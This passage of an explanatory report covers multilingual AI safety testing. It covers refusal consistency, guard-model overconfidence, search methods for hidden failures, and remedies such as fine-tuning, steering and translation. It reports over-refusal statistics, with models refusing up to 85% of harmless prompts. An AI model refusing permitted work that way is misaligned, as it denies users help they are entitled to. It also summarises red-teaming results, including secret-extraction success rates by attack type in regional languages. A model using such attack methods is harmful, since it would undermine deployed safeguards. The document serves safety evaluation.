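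Entropy is zero whether all ten answers are safe or all ten are unsafe, so it can't distinguish a model that always refuses from one that always complies. Across all the models Zhang and colleagues tested, English had both the lowest entropy and the highest rate of unsafe answers. This unusual result is largely due to xAI's Grok models, which failed often and consistently. Safer models tended to have higher entropy, with a correlation of 0.59, so low entropy would have been a misleading sign of safety.

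Inconsistent grading may also account for some of the extra variation. On a sample of answers, three automated graders agreed less with one another in Javanese and Bengali (0.66 and 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement) than in English (0.78). If a grader labels some answers "safe" and similar ones "unsafe", the model will look less consistent than it is.

Ten attempts can also miss rare failures. A model that gives an unsafe answer 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of giving ten safe answers in a row (0.95<sup>10</sup>), which would make the measured entropy zero.

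Response entropy has a more basic drawback as a live warning, because calculating it requires a grader that can tell safe answers from unsafe ones in the language concerned. A developer who had such a grader could use it to block the unsafe answers directly. Repeated sampling is more useful before release, to find prompts on which the model is close to switching between safe and unsafe answers.

The evidence on variation partly contradicts the claim that models fail without warning. Many prompts in low-resource languages produce visibly unstable decisions, but the most dependable failures, which would be the most useful to someone with bad intentions, show no variation.

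### Guard models that are confidently wrong

Unlike a chatbot, a guard model gives a confidence score for its judgement of whether a text is safe. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 guard models and counted overconfident errors, meaning wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence. These errors are unknown unknowns in the strict sense. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard was among the best at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones, but it made substantially more overconfident errors than the researchers' own model, LLaDA-Guard.

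| Guard model | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8 | 0.63 |

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the guard gave to the correct label, averaged over all texts. Confident errors raise it sharply: a wrong verdict with 60% confidence has a loss of 0.9, while one with 99.9% confidence has a loss of 6.9. Llama Guard 4 had a lower ECE than Qwen3Guard but more than three times its log loss, so it must have made some errors with extreme confidence.

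Lek and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to how most guard models work. These models predict a single word, "safe" or "unsafe", and can learn to do so from a few telltale phrases. When the researchers gave the guards prompts a little at a time, scores often jumped to near-certainty as soon as a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, even in a harmless context. LLaDA-Guard instead hides some of the words and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming the text is safe, then assuming it is unsafe. It chooses the label that makes the hidden words more likely, so its decision depends on more of the text.

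A guard that relies on English giveaway phrases might be just as certain that a Tamil text is safe, because the text contains none of those phrases. This would fit WildGuard's very low score on Tamil in RabakBench, but that score reflects only WildGuard's verdicts, not its confidence in them. Lek and colleagues report their results by test set, not by language, so their results can't show how confident guards are on Tamil.

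The closest to a direct answer is *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), a benchmark of classifier calibration in different languages whose categories include harmful and toxic text. It concludes that a system with confidence cut-offs checked only in English makes markedly less reliable decisions for speakers of lower-resource languages, without any sign that it is doing so. It recommends that developers measure and publish calibration for each language before deployment.

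That is good evidence that classifiers can fail without showing uncertainty outside English, and guard models are classifiers. It does not show how often a particular guard passes harmful requests in, say, Yoruba with more than 90% confidence. A developer could measure this with little effort, since the guard already produces confidence scores and the only thing missing is a set of labelled examples in Yoruba.

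### Asking a model whether it will refuse

A more direct test for chatbots would be to ask a model about its own refusals, and the design of *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) would suit this. The researchers give a model a request and ask it to predict whether it would refuse, and to rate its confidence and the harmfulness of the request from 1 to 5. They then give it the same request in a new conversation, with no record of the prediction, and compare its response with its prediction. The set has 300 requests, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and two paraphrases of each.

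Running the same requests in English and Yoruba would separate failures that now look alike. Suppose a model predicts that it will refuse a harmful request in Yoruba, then complies. A confidence of 2 in that prediction would have given some warning of the failure, while a confidence of 5 would have been falsely reassuring.

The model might also have predicted, with full confidence, that it would comply. Its prediction would then be accurate, and the confidence score would again be no help. The harmfulness rating would be more useful. If the model rated the request 5 for harm and still expected to answer it, that would be a clear warning, whereas a rating of 1 would suggest that it did not recognise the harm.

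Probes give some reason to expect the first of these results, at least for openly harmful requests. Aziz and colleagues used the models' activations to tell such requests from ordinary ones, even in languages where the models seldom refused. However, Wang and colleagues found that this separation often weakens outside English. Users and reviewers don't see the activations, so the activations serve as a warning only if the developer builds a probe, checks it in the language concerned and monitors its scores.

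## How can developers find failures they did not think to test for?

Developers who want to improve a guard model often ask people to label the requests it is least certain about. This common form of active learning usually makes good use of the labellers' time, because a model learns a lot from borderline cases. But, like any review rule based on low confidence, it misses requests that the model confidently misclassifies.

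Random checks can find such mistakes, but slowly. Attenberg and colleagues give the example of a filter for hate speech, which appears on less than 0.1% of web pages. Suppose the filter correctly classifies 95% of pages with hate speech and 95% of pages without it. Of 20,000 random pages, about 20 would contain hate speech, and the filter would miss one. Reviewers would have to read all 20,000 pages to find it, including about 1,000 harmless pages that the filter had flagged. To find a miss in a language that makes up 1% of the pages, they would have to read about 2 million.

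### Paying people to beat the model

Attenberg and colleagues instead paid online workers to look for pages that a classifier would get wrong. Workers earned one cent for every five pages they submitted and up to 50 cents for each mistake that trusted judges confirmed. The researchers had to change the design several times:

- At first, workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded. The researchers began showing them the classifier's verdict immediately, so that they could decide whether it was wrong before submitting the page.
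- Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. The researchers split the task in two, so that one version paid only for offensive pages that the classifier had passed.
- Finally, the researchers tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. A mistake made with nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and a hesitant one earned less.

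For comparison, reviewers checked random pages spread evenly across the classifier's confidence levels. The classifier was wrong on 9% of these pages for hate speech and 16% for adult content, compared with 27% and just over 25% of the pages the workers submitted. This comparison favours the workers, who had seen the verdicts and chose which pages to submit. The kind of error they found is more informative than the rate, because in a quarter of their successes the classifier had passed an offensive page with 100% confidence.

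The mistakes the workers found also had something in common. A new classifier trained on some of them did well on the rest but poorly on the errors from the random checks, so the two methods were evidently finding different kinds of failure.

A developer could run the same game with bilingual people and a guard model if it had judges who could read each language. A chatbot would be harder to test this way without a confidence score for setting the bonuses.

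### Searching in groups

Lakkaraju and colleagues gave the search to an algorithm and used people only to check labels. Applied to a guard model, their method would work like this:

1. Collect the requests that the guard confidently labelled safe. The researchers used a cut-off of 65% confidence.
2. Sort them into groups with similar features and similar confidence scores.
3. Have a person check one random request from each group.
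4. Score every group, check another request from the group with the highest score, and repeat until the budget runs out. The researchers' budget covered 20% of the items.

Algorithms like this are called multi-armed bandits, after slot machines, because a gambler faces the same choice between a machine that has paid out and one that is still largely untried. Leaving out labelling costs and an adjustment for groups that are running out of items, the score of group *i* is:

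score<sub>i</sub> = *m*<sub>i</sub> + √(2 ln *n* / *n*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *m*<sub>i</sub> is the share of checked items in the group that the model got wrong, *n*<sub>i</sub> is the number checked in that group and *n* is the number checked overall. The square root is a bonus for groups that people have rarely checked. With invented numbers:

| Group | Checked | Wrong | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
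| English, fraud | 10 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Yoruba, fraud | 10 | 4 | 0.79 | 1.19 |
| Mixed Hindi and English, self-harm | 2 | 0 | 1.76 | 1.76 |

The algorithm assigns the next check to the mixed-language group, even though people have found no mistakes there. If they also find none in the next three checks of that group, the algorithm moves to Yoruba.

The researchers tested the method on text and on cat and dog pictures like those in their illustration. The algorithm soon concentrated on groups of white and brown dogs, which were missing from the training pictures, and mostly ignored white cats. It came closer to an ideal search than either random checks or checks of the items above the cut-off that the model was least confident about.

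If the groups were combinations of language and harm type, 100 languages and 14 harm types would require people to make 1,400 checks before the algorithm could start choosing between groups. The groups would also reflect what the developer already had in mind. The search could show that Yoruba fraud requests are a weak point, but it could easily miss a local harm that isn't on the list. It can't find failures in Igala if nobody has collected requests in that language, whereas a paid worker could write some.

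Labelling costs could even push the search back towards English. The full method scores each check 1 if it finds a mistake and 0 if it doesn't, then subtracts 0.2 times the labelling cost, which is scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose a check in Igala has the maximum cost and finds a mistake 15% of the time. Its average score is 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05. A free check in English that finds a mistake 1% of the time averages 0.01, so the algorithm would come to prefer English.

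Bansal and Weld (2018) also objected, in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, that the bandit method values a near-copy of a known failure as highly as a new kind. In their test on pictures, it kept returning similar-looking tabby cats. They proposed rewarding each discovery according to how much of the test set resembles it but not earlier discoveries. Their search scored 24% to 46% higher than the bandit on this measure, though the bandit was not designed to maximise it.

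A bandit algorithm choosing which languages to test might keep confirming failures in Yoruba while barely testing Hausa. Rewarding it for finding failures that resemble many requests in a test set would help, but only if the set were balanced across languages. If most of the requests were in English, a failure in English would resemble more of them and earn a higher reward.

Later researchers combined people and algorithms. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* learns simple rules that approximate a model's confident decisions and presents them to crowd workers as a challenge. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, asked people and GPT-3.5 to describe known failures and then guess at different ones. Training on examples built from their answers reduced confident errors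 by 19% on average, though only on English tasks and with older models.

### Red-teaming by native speakers

Native speakers can also suggest harms that a developer's list leaves out. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence organised a red-teaming challenge for people from nine Asian countries. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology took part in person, and 308 people from seven countries took part online.

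The challenge dealt only with stereotypes. Before it began, the experts discussed which biases mattered most in their countries, starting from the categories in an American benchmark. The Indian experts added caste, which the benchmark lacks, and the Vietnamese experts pointed out that age bias in their country tends to favour older people.

Participants then tested four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, without knowing which was which. They worked in English and in a regional language, and the organisers told them to write like ordinary users instead of attacking the model. When a participant flagged an answer as biased, trained annotators decided whether to accept it. In the in-person event, an accepted answer earned three points if it took one prompt and one point if it took three. Teams also earned bonuses for covering several kinds of bias and for unusual approaches, which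 encouraged the variety that Bansal and Weld wanted.

The in-person event produced 1,335 accepted answers, 86% of them after a single prompt. In one, a model described a Chinese family's typical weekend, with the father taking the children to a national park while the mother cooked and did housework. Annotators accepted 49% of the answers flagged in English and 67% of those flagged in regional languages. For biases specific to one country, they accepted 44% in English and 77% in regional languages.

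These percentages measure how often annotators agreed with participants, not how often the models failed. Participants also wrote different prompts for each model, and their fluency in each language may have affected the results. Some prompts forced a choice between two groups, and IMDA suspects that models sometimes picked whichever came first. The challenge was a good way to find local stereotypes, but it can't show whether a model would refuse a request in Thai for help with fraud.

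*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) argues for more public exercises of this kind. It takes up the criticism that developers' own red teams are not diverse enough and favour the developer's categories of harm over those that users might suggest. Some of its authors work for IMDA or Humane Intelligence, so they have an interest in the format.

A second challenge in January 2026 brought together more than 80 experts from 14 countries and added languages with less data, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. This time they tested simulated applications. Each of seven applications held a piece of text that it was supposed to keep secret, and participants tried to extract it in English and in their regional language. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

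| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that obscures the intent | 48% | 59% |
| Unusual tokens | 22% | 53% |
| Appeals to social and cultural norms | 38% | 26% |
| Misleading context | 46% | 47% |

This comparison is fairer than the one in 2024 because the seven tasks were the same in both languages, although participants still chose their own prompts. Regional languages did much worse on unusual tokens but better on social and cultural appeals. The Vietnamese team also found an approach that quickly worked in Vietnamese but worked less well in other regional languages, such as Malay. So a developer that fixes a weakness in one language can't assume that it has found the weaknesses in another.

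Testing a company's own product can turn up different problems. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) describes tests of a Thai bank's internal chatbot in Thai, Thai in Latin letters, English, and a mix of English and Thai. The chatbot was supposed to explain staff benefits, but in one Thai test it named specific shares in a way that could be taken as investment advice.

### Why nobody can test everything

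Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of some kind of request. The chance that it answers *n* independent prompts safely is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester therefore needs:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

| Failure rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A handful of prompts is enough to reveal a failure rate as high as GPT-4's in Zulu in 2023. Finding rarer failures takes many more prompts, and they have to be a random sample of the requests that matter, because repeating one prompt shows only how the model handles that prompt.

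Deng and colleagues used 315 prompts per language, enough to detect a 1% failure rate across all harms combined. Dividing them evenly among 14 harm types would leave 22 or 23 for each, enough to detect only failure rates of about 12% or more.

Testing 14 harm types in 100 languages, with 299 prompts for each type in each language, would take 418,600 prompts. Reading the answers at one minute each would take a person about 7,000 hours, or three and a half years of full-time work. Automated graders are faster, but the joint testing exercise led by Singapore showed that they can miss many unsafe answers in some languages. The 100 languages also form 4,950 pairs, and testing every pair as mixed text would take another 20.7 million prompts. Testing each of the world's roughly 7,000 languages separately would take 29.3 million.

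The developer would have to repeat all of this for each new model. If the true failure rate were 1% in all 1,400 combinations of language and harm type, about 70 of them would show no failures by chance.

Some newer methods try to find more failures with a limited testing budget. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) first samples a few answers to every prompt. It then uses features of the prompts to predict which ones with no failures so far are most likely to produce one, and samples those many more times. On the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, this found more hidden failures for the same budget. *ProbeLLM* (2026) automatically searches for groups of related failures instead of isolated ones. Either method could help in a language, but only after someone has included that language in the tests.

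### Which languages should developers test?

Since developers can't test everything, the Frontier Model Forum suggests three tiers of language coverage for evaluations of weapons and cyber risks. High-priority languages would get full evaluations, a second group would get basic ones, and low-resource languages would get a "minimum safety floor" and targeted research. Developers would choose the high-priority languages based on number of speakers, the presence of people likely to misuse the model, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources.

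Tiers are a sensible way to divide limited effort, but the Forum does not name any languages or specify how many prompts each tier needs. Choosing languages partly by available resources risks giving the least testing to the languages where safety training is weakest. Scots Gaelic has few speakers and little data, so it would probably be in the bottom tier, yet it was one of GPT-4's weakest languages in 2023.

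The Forum partly addresses this by recommending that adversarial tests cover more languages than ordinary tests, because an attacker can use any language, including one that few people normally use with the model. This is probably its most important advice on coverage. But even a minimum of 59 prompts per language, enough to detect a 5% failure rate, would require 413,000 prompts for 7,000 languages, nearly as many as the detailed test of 100 languages.

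Developers could reduce the amount of testing by asking harmless questions first and running adversarial tests only in languages where the model gives useful answers. They would need to repeat this screening for each new model, since it may give useful answers in languages where the previous one did not.

### Testing the model and the product separately

The Forum also advises developers to test the model and the deployed product separately, because a failure outside English could come from the model or from the classifiers around it. In this invented example, a guard model blocks some of the harmful answers that the main model produces:

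| | English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers from the model alone | 10% | 40% |
| Share of those that the guard blocks | 90% | 10% |
| Harmful answers that reach users | 1% | 36% |

A developer that tested only the finished product would see the rates of 1% and 36% and might decide to retrain the model. Cutting the model's Yoruba rate to 10% would still let harmful answers through for 9% of requests. Making the guard as effective in Yoruba as in English would reduce the rate to 4% without retraining the model. A developer that tested only the model would not learn that the guard barely works in Yoruba.

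The product also needs its own test because parts other than the model can change the result. For instance, the system prompt from Anthropic's chat product greatly reduced Claude Fable 5.1's unsafe responses. A test of the model alone would probably not have shown that the Thai bank's benefits chatbot could give investment advice.

### Predicting results in untested languages

A developer could also use results from tested languages to estimate how a model will do in untested ones. Predictors might include the amount of web text in a language, its language family, or how similarly the model represents a sentence and its English translation. In the toxicity study by Li and colleagues, this last measure explained only about half of the variation between languages.

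Averaging a model's unsafe-response rates in several languages can give a poor prediction of its rate in another. In GPT-4's 2023 results, the average for Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani was 29%, but the rate for Zulu was 53%. The average for Zulu, Scots Gaelic and Hmong was 42%, but the rate for Guarani was 16%.

More sophisticated models should do better, but they need suitable data. Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, for example, relies partly on the extra difficulty of particular prompts in each language, which developers can measure only with test results in that language.

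Predictions are therefore more useful for deciding what to test first than for declaring a language safe. A developer should also test some languages where it expects few failures, because otherwise it would not find out if those predictions were wrong.

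## Which remedies narrow the gap, and what do they cost?

A developer that finds its model answering harmful requests in Yoruba can retrain the model, adjust its activations while it runs, use a better guard model, or handle Yoruba requests more cautiously. Any of these can also make the system refuse more harmless requests.

### How often do models already refuse harmless requests?

In *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024) tested five leading models in each of the European Union's 24 official languages, using 100 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They found no evidence that the models refused more of these prompts in languages with less web text, but refusals were common throughout. The published regression implies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 70% of the prompts and Gemini 1.5 more than 85%.

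*TukaBench* found something similar in English and six African languages. Models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts, with no clear difference between English and the African languages. However, their answers to harmless prompts were more often incoherent or off-target in the African languages.

Models refuse harmless prompts much less often when the prompts are ordinary instructions, but the refusal rate then varies by language. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, models refused about one in ten such prompts in low-resource languages and hardly any in high-resource ones. Qwen2.5 7B did worst in Yoruba, refusing 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones, so whether a request was harmful made almost no difference. A developer testing only harmful prompts would conclude that Yoruba was the safest of Qwen's six low-resource languages.

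### Training on multilingual safety data

Deng and colleagues proposed an early method, Self-Defence, in which a model generates its own safety examples in several languages and the developer fine-tunes it on a mix of these and ordinary examples. The method needs few human writers, but according to Kanepajs and colleagues it also increased refusals of harmless prompts.

Generating such data is awkward because a well-trained model may refuse to write or translate a harmful request. *How I Aligned Your Model* avoids much of this problem with templates:

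1. A model removes the words that make an English request harmful and leaves labelled slots in their place. A request to kill a person becomes "How do I kill ⟨target⟩?"
2. The model translates the template, which it is less likely to refuse because the template is harmless by itself.
3. It fills the slots in the new language, sometimes with harmful terms and sometimes with harmless ones, such as "weeds". Some versions use local groups, organisations or events.
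4. Other models check whether the harmful versions are still harmful, the harmless ones really are harmless, and the wording is natural.

The researchers applied this to 2,500 English prompts across 44 languages, reserving 500 of the prompts and everything derived from them for testing. They built a second test set from 200 other prompts in 60 languages. Native or fluent speakers of 11 languages rated samples 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some of the over-refusal measured on these prompts may be reasonable caution.

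They then fine-tuned several open models on the data and followed this with preference training on the models' own answers. The table shows results for four chatbots before and after both stages. The first two columns come from the 60-language test set.

| Model | Unsafe responses | Over-refusal | General knowledge | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 61.6% → 61.7% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
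| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 70.2% → 64.0% | 80.2% → 72.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 67.1% → 62.3% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 72.0% → 63.6% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

All four models became safer. Both versions of Apertus also refused fewer harmless requests, while Olmo refused about seven times as many. The order of training also mattered. Llama's over-refusal rose to 14.1% after fine-tuning, and preference training then lowered it to 5.3%.

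The loss of 7 to 16 points in maths is a serious drawback for a general chatbot. The researchers suspect it was caused by the ordinary instruction data they mixed in and by overly aggressive fine-tuning. If so, a developer with better data could avoid some of the loss. The same training lowered the maths score of the pretrained version of Apertus by only 3 points, though that version's score was lower to begin with.

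Models reportedly improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those included, and the test set covers at least 16 of the missing languages. This is encouraging for developers that can't write training data in every language. However, the training and test prompts come from the same template process. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, a toxicity test built by other researchers, two of the four models improved and two got slightly worse, including Llama, whose score rose from 4.4% to 6.1%.

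Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested more directly which languages a developer needs to include in safety training. They started with two versions of Llama 3.1 from which other developers had removed the refusal direction, so that any refusals would come from the new training. The training data contained 2,889 examples in each of 12 European languages, and each example had a harmful prompt, a refusal to prefer and a harmful answer to avoid. In the table of average unsafe-response rates, the "larger" languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the "smaller" ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

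| Languages in the training data | 8B model, larger | 8B model, smaller | 70B model, larger | 70B model, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six larger languages | 2.6% | 3.8% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

English examples alone restored most of the lost protection in every language. Training the 70B model in all twelve languages worked much better still, but it used twelve times as many examples, which may explain part of the improvement. In the smaller languages, the 8B model did better with English-only training than with training in all twelve. The paper's text describes the twelve-language data as best for both models, but its table contradicts this.

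Training in the target language is not always best, either. The 8B model gave unsafe answers to 8.1% of Latvian prompts after training only in Latvian and to 6.2% after training only in English. Shen and colleagues had also found little benefit from fine-tuning on a single low-resource language.

English-only training also made the 8B model much less likely to reply in the user's language, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English counts as safe, but it may be no use to a Slovak speaker who needs to know why the model refused.

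General-knowledge scores fell by only about 0.3 points on average after training in all twelve languages, far less than with the template data. But every training example taught the model to refuse, and the main results include no test on harmless requests. The "smaller" languages have far more web text than Yoruba or Khmer, and Polish is in the top tier by share of Common Crawl.

Developers may need less data than this if people write it. Kanepajs and colleagues cite a study in which 900 prompts, half of them requiring local knowledge, cut the success rate of jailbreaks by more than half.

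### Adjusting the model's activations

Aziz and colleagues left the model's weights alone and used the harmfulness signal already present in its activations. Their remedy has four steps:

1. Compute a harmfulness direction for each of ten high-resource languages. Together, these directions give every prompt ten scores instead of one.
2. Train a small classifier to label prompts as harmful or harmless from the ten scores.
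3. Add 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language to the classifier's training data, and use them to help choose its threshold for that language.
4. When the model receives a prompt, run the classifier. If it labels the prompt harmful, add the shared harmfulness direction to the activations. If it labels the prompt harmless, remove the direction.

The method adds the same amount of the direction to every prompt labelled harmful:

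λ = *Q*<sub>0.75</sub>(harmful scores) − *Q*<sub>0.25</sub>(harmless scores)

Three-quarters of harmful prompts in high-resource languages score below *Q*<sub>0.75</sub>, and a quarter of harmless ones score below *Q*<sub>0.25</sub>. In the earlier threshold example, λ would be about 5.3, enough to raise the average harmful prompt in the low-resource language well past the threshold. Removing the direction from the other prompts is meant to prevent over-refusal.

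The table shows average refusal rates in the study's six low-resource languages, before and after steering. Selectivity is the first rate minus the second.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% → 62.7% | 13.5% → 20.2% | 15.3 → 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.3% → 90.8% | 10.1% → 11.3% | 60.1 → 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% → 48.0% | 5.9% → 6.5% | 26.6 → 41.5 |
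| Average | 43.9% → 67.2% | 9.8% → 12.7% | 34.0 → 54.5 |

The models averaged 34.0 without steering. Two rival steering methods were tested with the same examples. CAST made almost no difference, averaging 33.6, while AdaSteer lowered the average to 6.8, mainly by refusing 52.8% of harmless prompts.

The new method's average gain of about 20 points is large for 64 examples per language, but Llama still failed to refuse more than half of the harmful prompts. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 87.2% of harmful prompts but also 48.6% of harmless ones. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, so over-refusal would probably be higher on prompts that resemble harmful ones.

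Without examples from the target language, the method still helped Qwen and Gemma, but it reduced Llama's selectivity from 26.6 to 19.0. Examples from one low-resource language sometimes helped in another. For Gemma, the classifier's average F1 score was 0.912 with examples from the test language and 0.908 with examples from a different low-resource language. For Llama, it fell from 0.804 to 0.628. Some languages may gain less from this kind of steering, as Bashkir and Tajik did in Ivanova's tests.

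Steering adds little delay for users, between 0.7% and 2.2% on answers of a fixed length. Aziz and colleagues also report that the models' general knowledge did not suffer, but their test could hardly have shown a loss, because before steering the models got only 23% to 35% of its four-option questions right in these languages, and guessing gets 25%.

The method requires access to the model's activations. Developers and anyone running an open model have that access, but a hospital or bank that uses a chatbot through an online service does not. Aziz and colleagues present the method as a way to diagnose failures and adjust refusals, and they say it doesn't replace multilingual safety training.

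### Guard models and the languages they claim to cover

Customers can add a guard model to any chatbot, including one whose internals they can't access. PolyGuard's developers report that it covers 17 languages, and Qwen3Guard's report 119. Tasawong and colleagues tested both models in English and seven Southeast Asian languages on their benchmark, SEA-SafeguardBench, which scores guards out of 100.

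| Guard model | Languages claimed | General prompts, English | General prompts, regional | Local norms and taboos, English | Local norms and taboos, regional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 0.5B | 17 | 91.3 | 75.8 | 40.8 | 32.4 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 8B | 17 | 92.2 | 85.2 | 53.8 | 41.0 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral 8B | 17 | 93.0 | 88.3 | 53.3 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 119 | 94.1 | 90.6 | 55.0 | 45.9 |

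PolyGuard's list of claimed languages includes only one of the seven regional languages, Thai, yet the better of the two 8B PolyGuard models came within about 2 points of Qwen3Guard on general prompts. Model size mattered more than the number of languages claimed, since the smallest PolyGuard lost over 15 points outside English. GPT-4o, a general chatbot not trained as a guard, beat all four guard models on both kinds of regional prompt (92.3 and 59.7).

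The guard may also perform poorly in a language on the list. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested the two guards on hate speech in eleven languages, all on PolyGuard's list. The guards had to rank hateful statements without slurs or insults above harmless sentences that look hateful, such as those that quote abuse to condemn it. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance, and a comparable score for individual native speakers.

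| | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native speakers | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Both guards performed close to chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi, though native speakers could tell the sentences apart. At its normal setting, PolyGuard missed 0.7% of the hateful statements in English and 40% in romanised Hindi. The test is harsh because both guards are built to judge requests to a chatbot, not to moderate hate speech. Two of the three researchers also work for Tuteliq, a company that builds safety-detection systems. Still, a customer told that a guard "covers Hindi" may know little about how well it handles the romanised Hindi that many people type.

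Astroware AI's HaloGuard, released in July 2026 after Tasawong and colleagues had published their benchmark, covers 46 languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that the team first translated only the harmful training examples, so nearly all of the guard's training text in non-Latin scripts was harmful. The guard then flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near-certainty. To fix this, the team also translated a harmless counterpart of each harmful example, with the same topic and vocabulary but a legitimate purpose.

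This only partly solved the problem. The table shows the smaller version's results on PolyGuardPrompts, a test set in 17 languages.

| Language | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| Arabic | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Hindi | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| Thai | 62.7% | 8.7% |

Astroware labels the last two rows "Indic" and "Southeast Asian", but the test set's only Indic language is Hindi and its only Southeast Asian language is Thai, and the published averages match only if each row covers that one language. The results therefore don't show how HaloGuard performs in Tamil or Burmese, which it is also claimed to cover. A version five times the size still flagged 60.7% of harmless Hindi prompts and 52.6% of harmless Thai ones.

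False alarms on this scale would be a serious problem for users, despite the low miss rate. If one in 1,000 Hindi requests is harmful, then out of 100,000 requests the smaller HaloGuard would stop 94 of the 100 harmful ones and block about 68,400 of the 99,900 harmless ones. It would block fewer harmless requests in real traffic, where they are easier to classify than in a test set, but a company could hardly deploy the guard in Hindi without first measuring how many.

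Claims of coverage may become even broader. *CREST* (2025) sorts 100 languages into groups and trains a guard model on 13 high-resource languages, one or two from each group. This saves a lot of data, but for the other 87 languages, "coverage" means that the developers expect the training to transfer.

### Translating requests into English first

If guards work best in English, a system could translate each request before checking it. *X-Guard* (2025) detects the language, translates the text into English and then classifies it with a 3-billion-parameter model. It classified 70.4% of more than 65,000 examples in 132 languages correctly. On the general prompts in SEA-SafeguardBench, it scored 84.0 in English and 80.7 in the regional languages. Qwen3Guard had about the same small gap between languages and scored around 10 points higher in both.

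Translation tends to fail on the words a guard most relies on to detect harm. *Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (2024) found mistranslated abbreviations and substance names among 111 translated items. The translation model also left a few items untranslated because of OpenAI's moderation rules. Kanepajs and colleagues checked 19 harmful Latvian prompts that models had answered and found that two had become harmless when translated from English. If translation preserves the meaning of 80% of harmful requests and the guard catches 90% of those, it will catch 72% of all harmful requests, plus any distorted ones it happens to flag.

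Translation errors can also be hard to detect. While preparing *HaloGuard 1.0*, Astroware found that over a quarter of one provider's Yoruba output fell into repetition. An automated checker rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that the company's own review found accurate. The company then switched off that check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, the languages where errors were most likely.

Mixed-language text is a particular problem for a system that begins by detecting the language, because a sentence that mixes Hindi and English has no single language to detect. A good translation might still help, since ShieldGemma flagged some prompts in the earlier test on mixed-language prompts for image generators only after researchers had translated them into English.

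Translating each request before the safety check adds a delay. Low-resource languages often need more tokens per word, so translation may be slowest and most expensive for speakers of these languages, the people it is supposed to protect.

A system can also translate a request into English, answer it in English, and translate the reply back. Krasnodębska and colleagues tried this with 50 harmless tasks per language and had a model grade the results. Translation made the 8B Llama models' answers in the six smaller languages more fluent and correct, but the 70B models gained little. Translation may therefore improve service where a model writes a language badly, but mostly adds delay and loses nuance where the model already writes it well. Similarly, Kanepajs and colleagues say that telling a model to "think in English" may make it safer but less useful for tasks specific to a language or culture.

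### Asking for clarification or applying stricter rules

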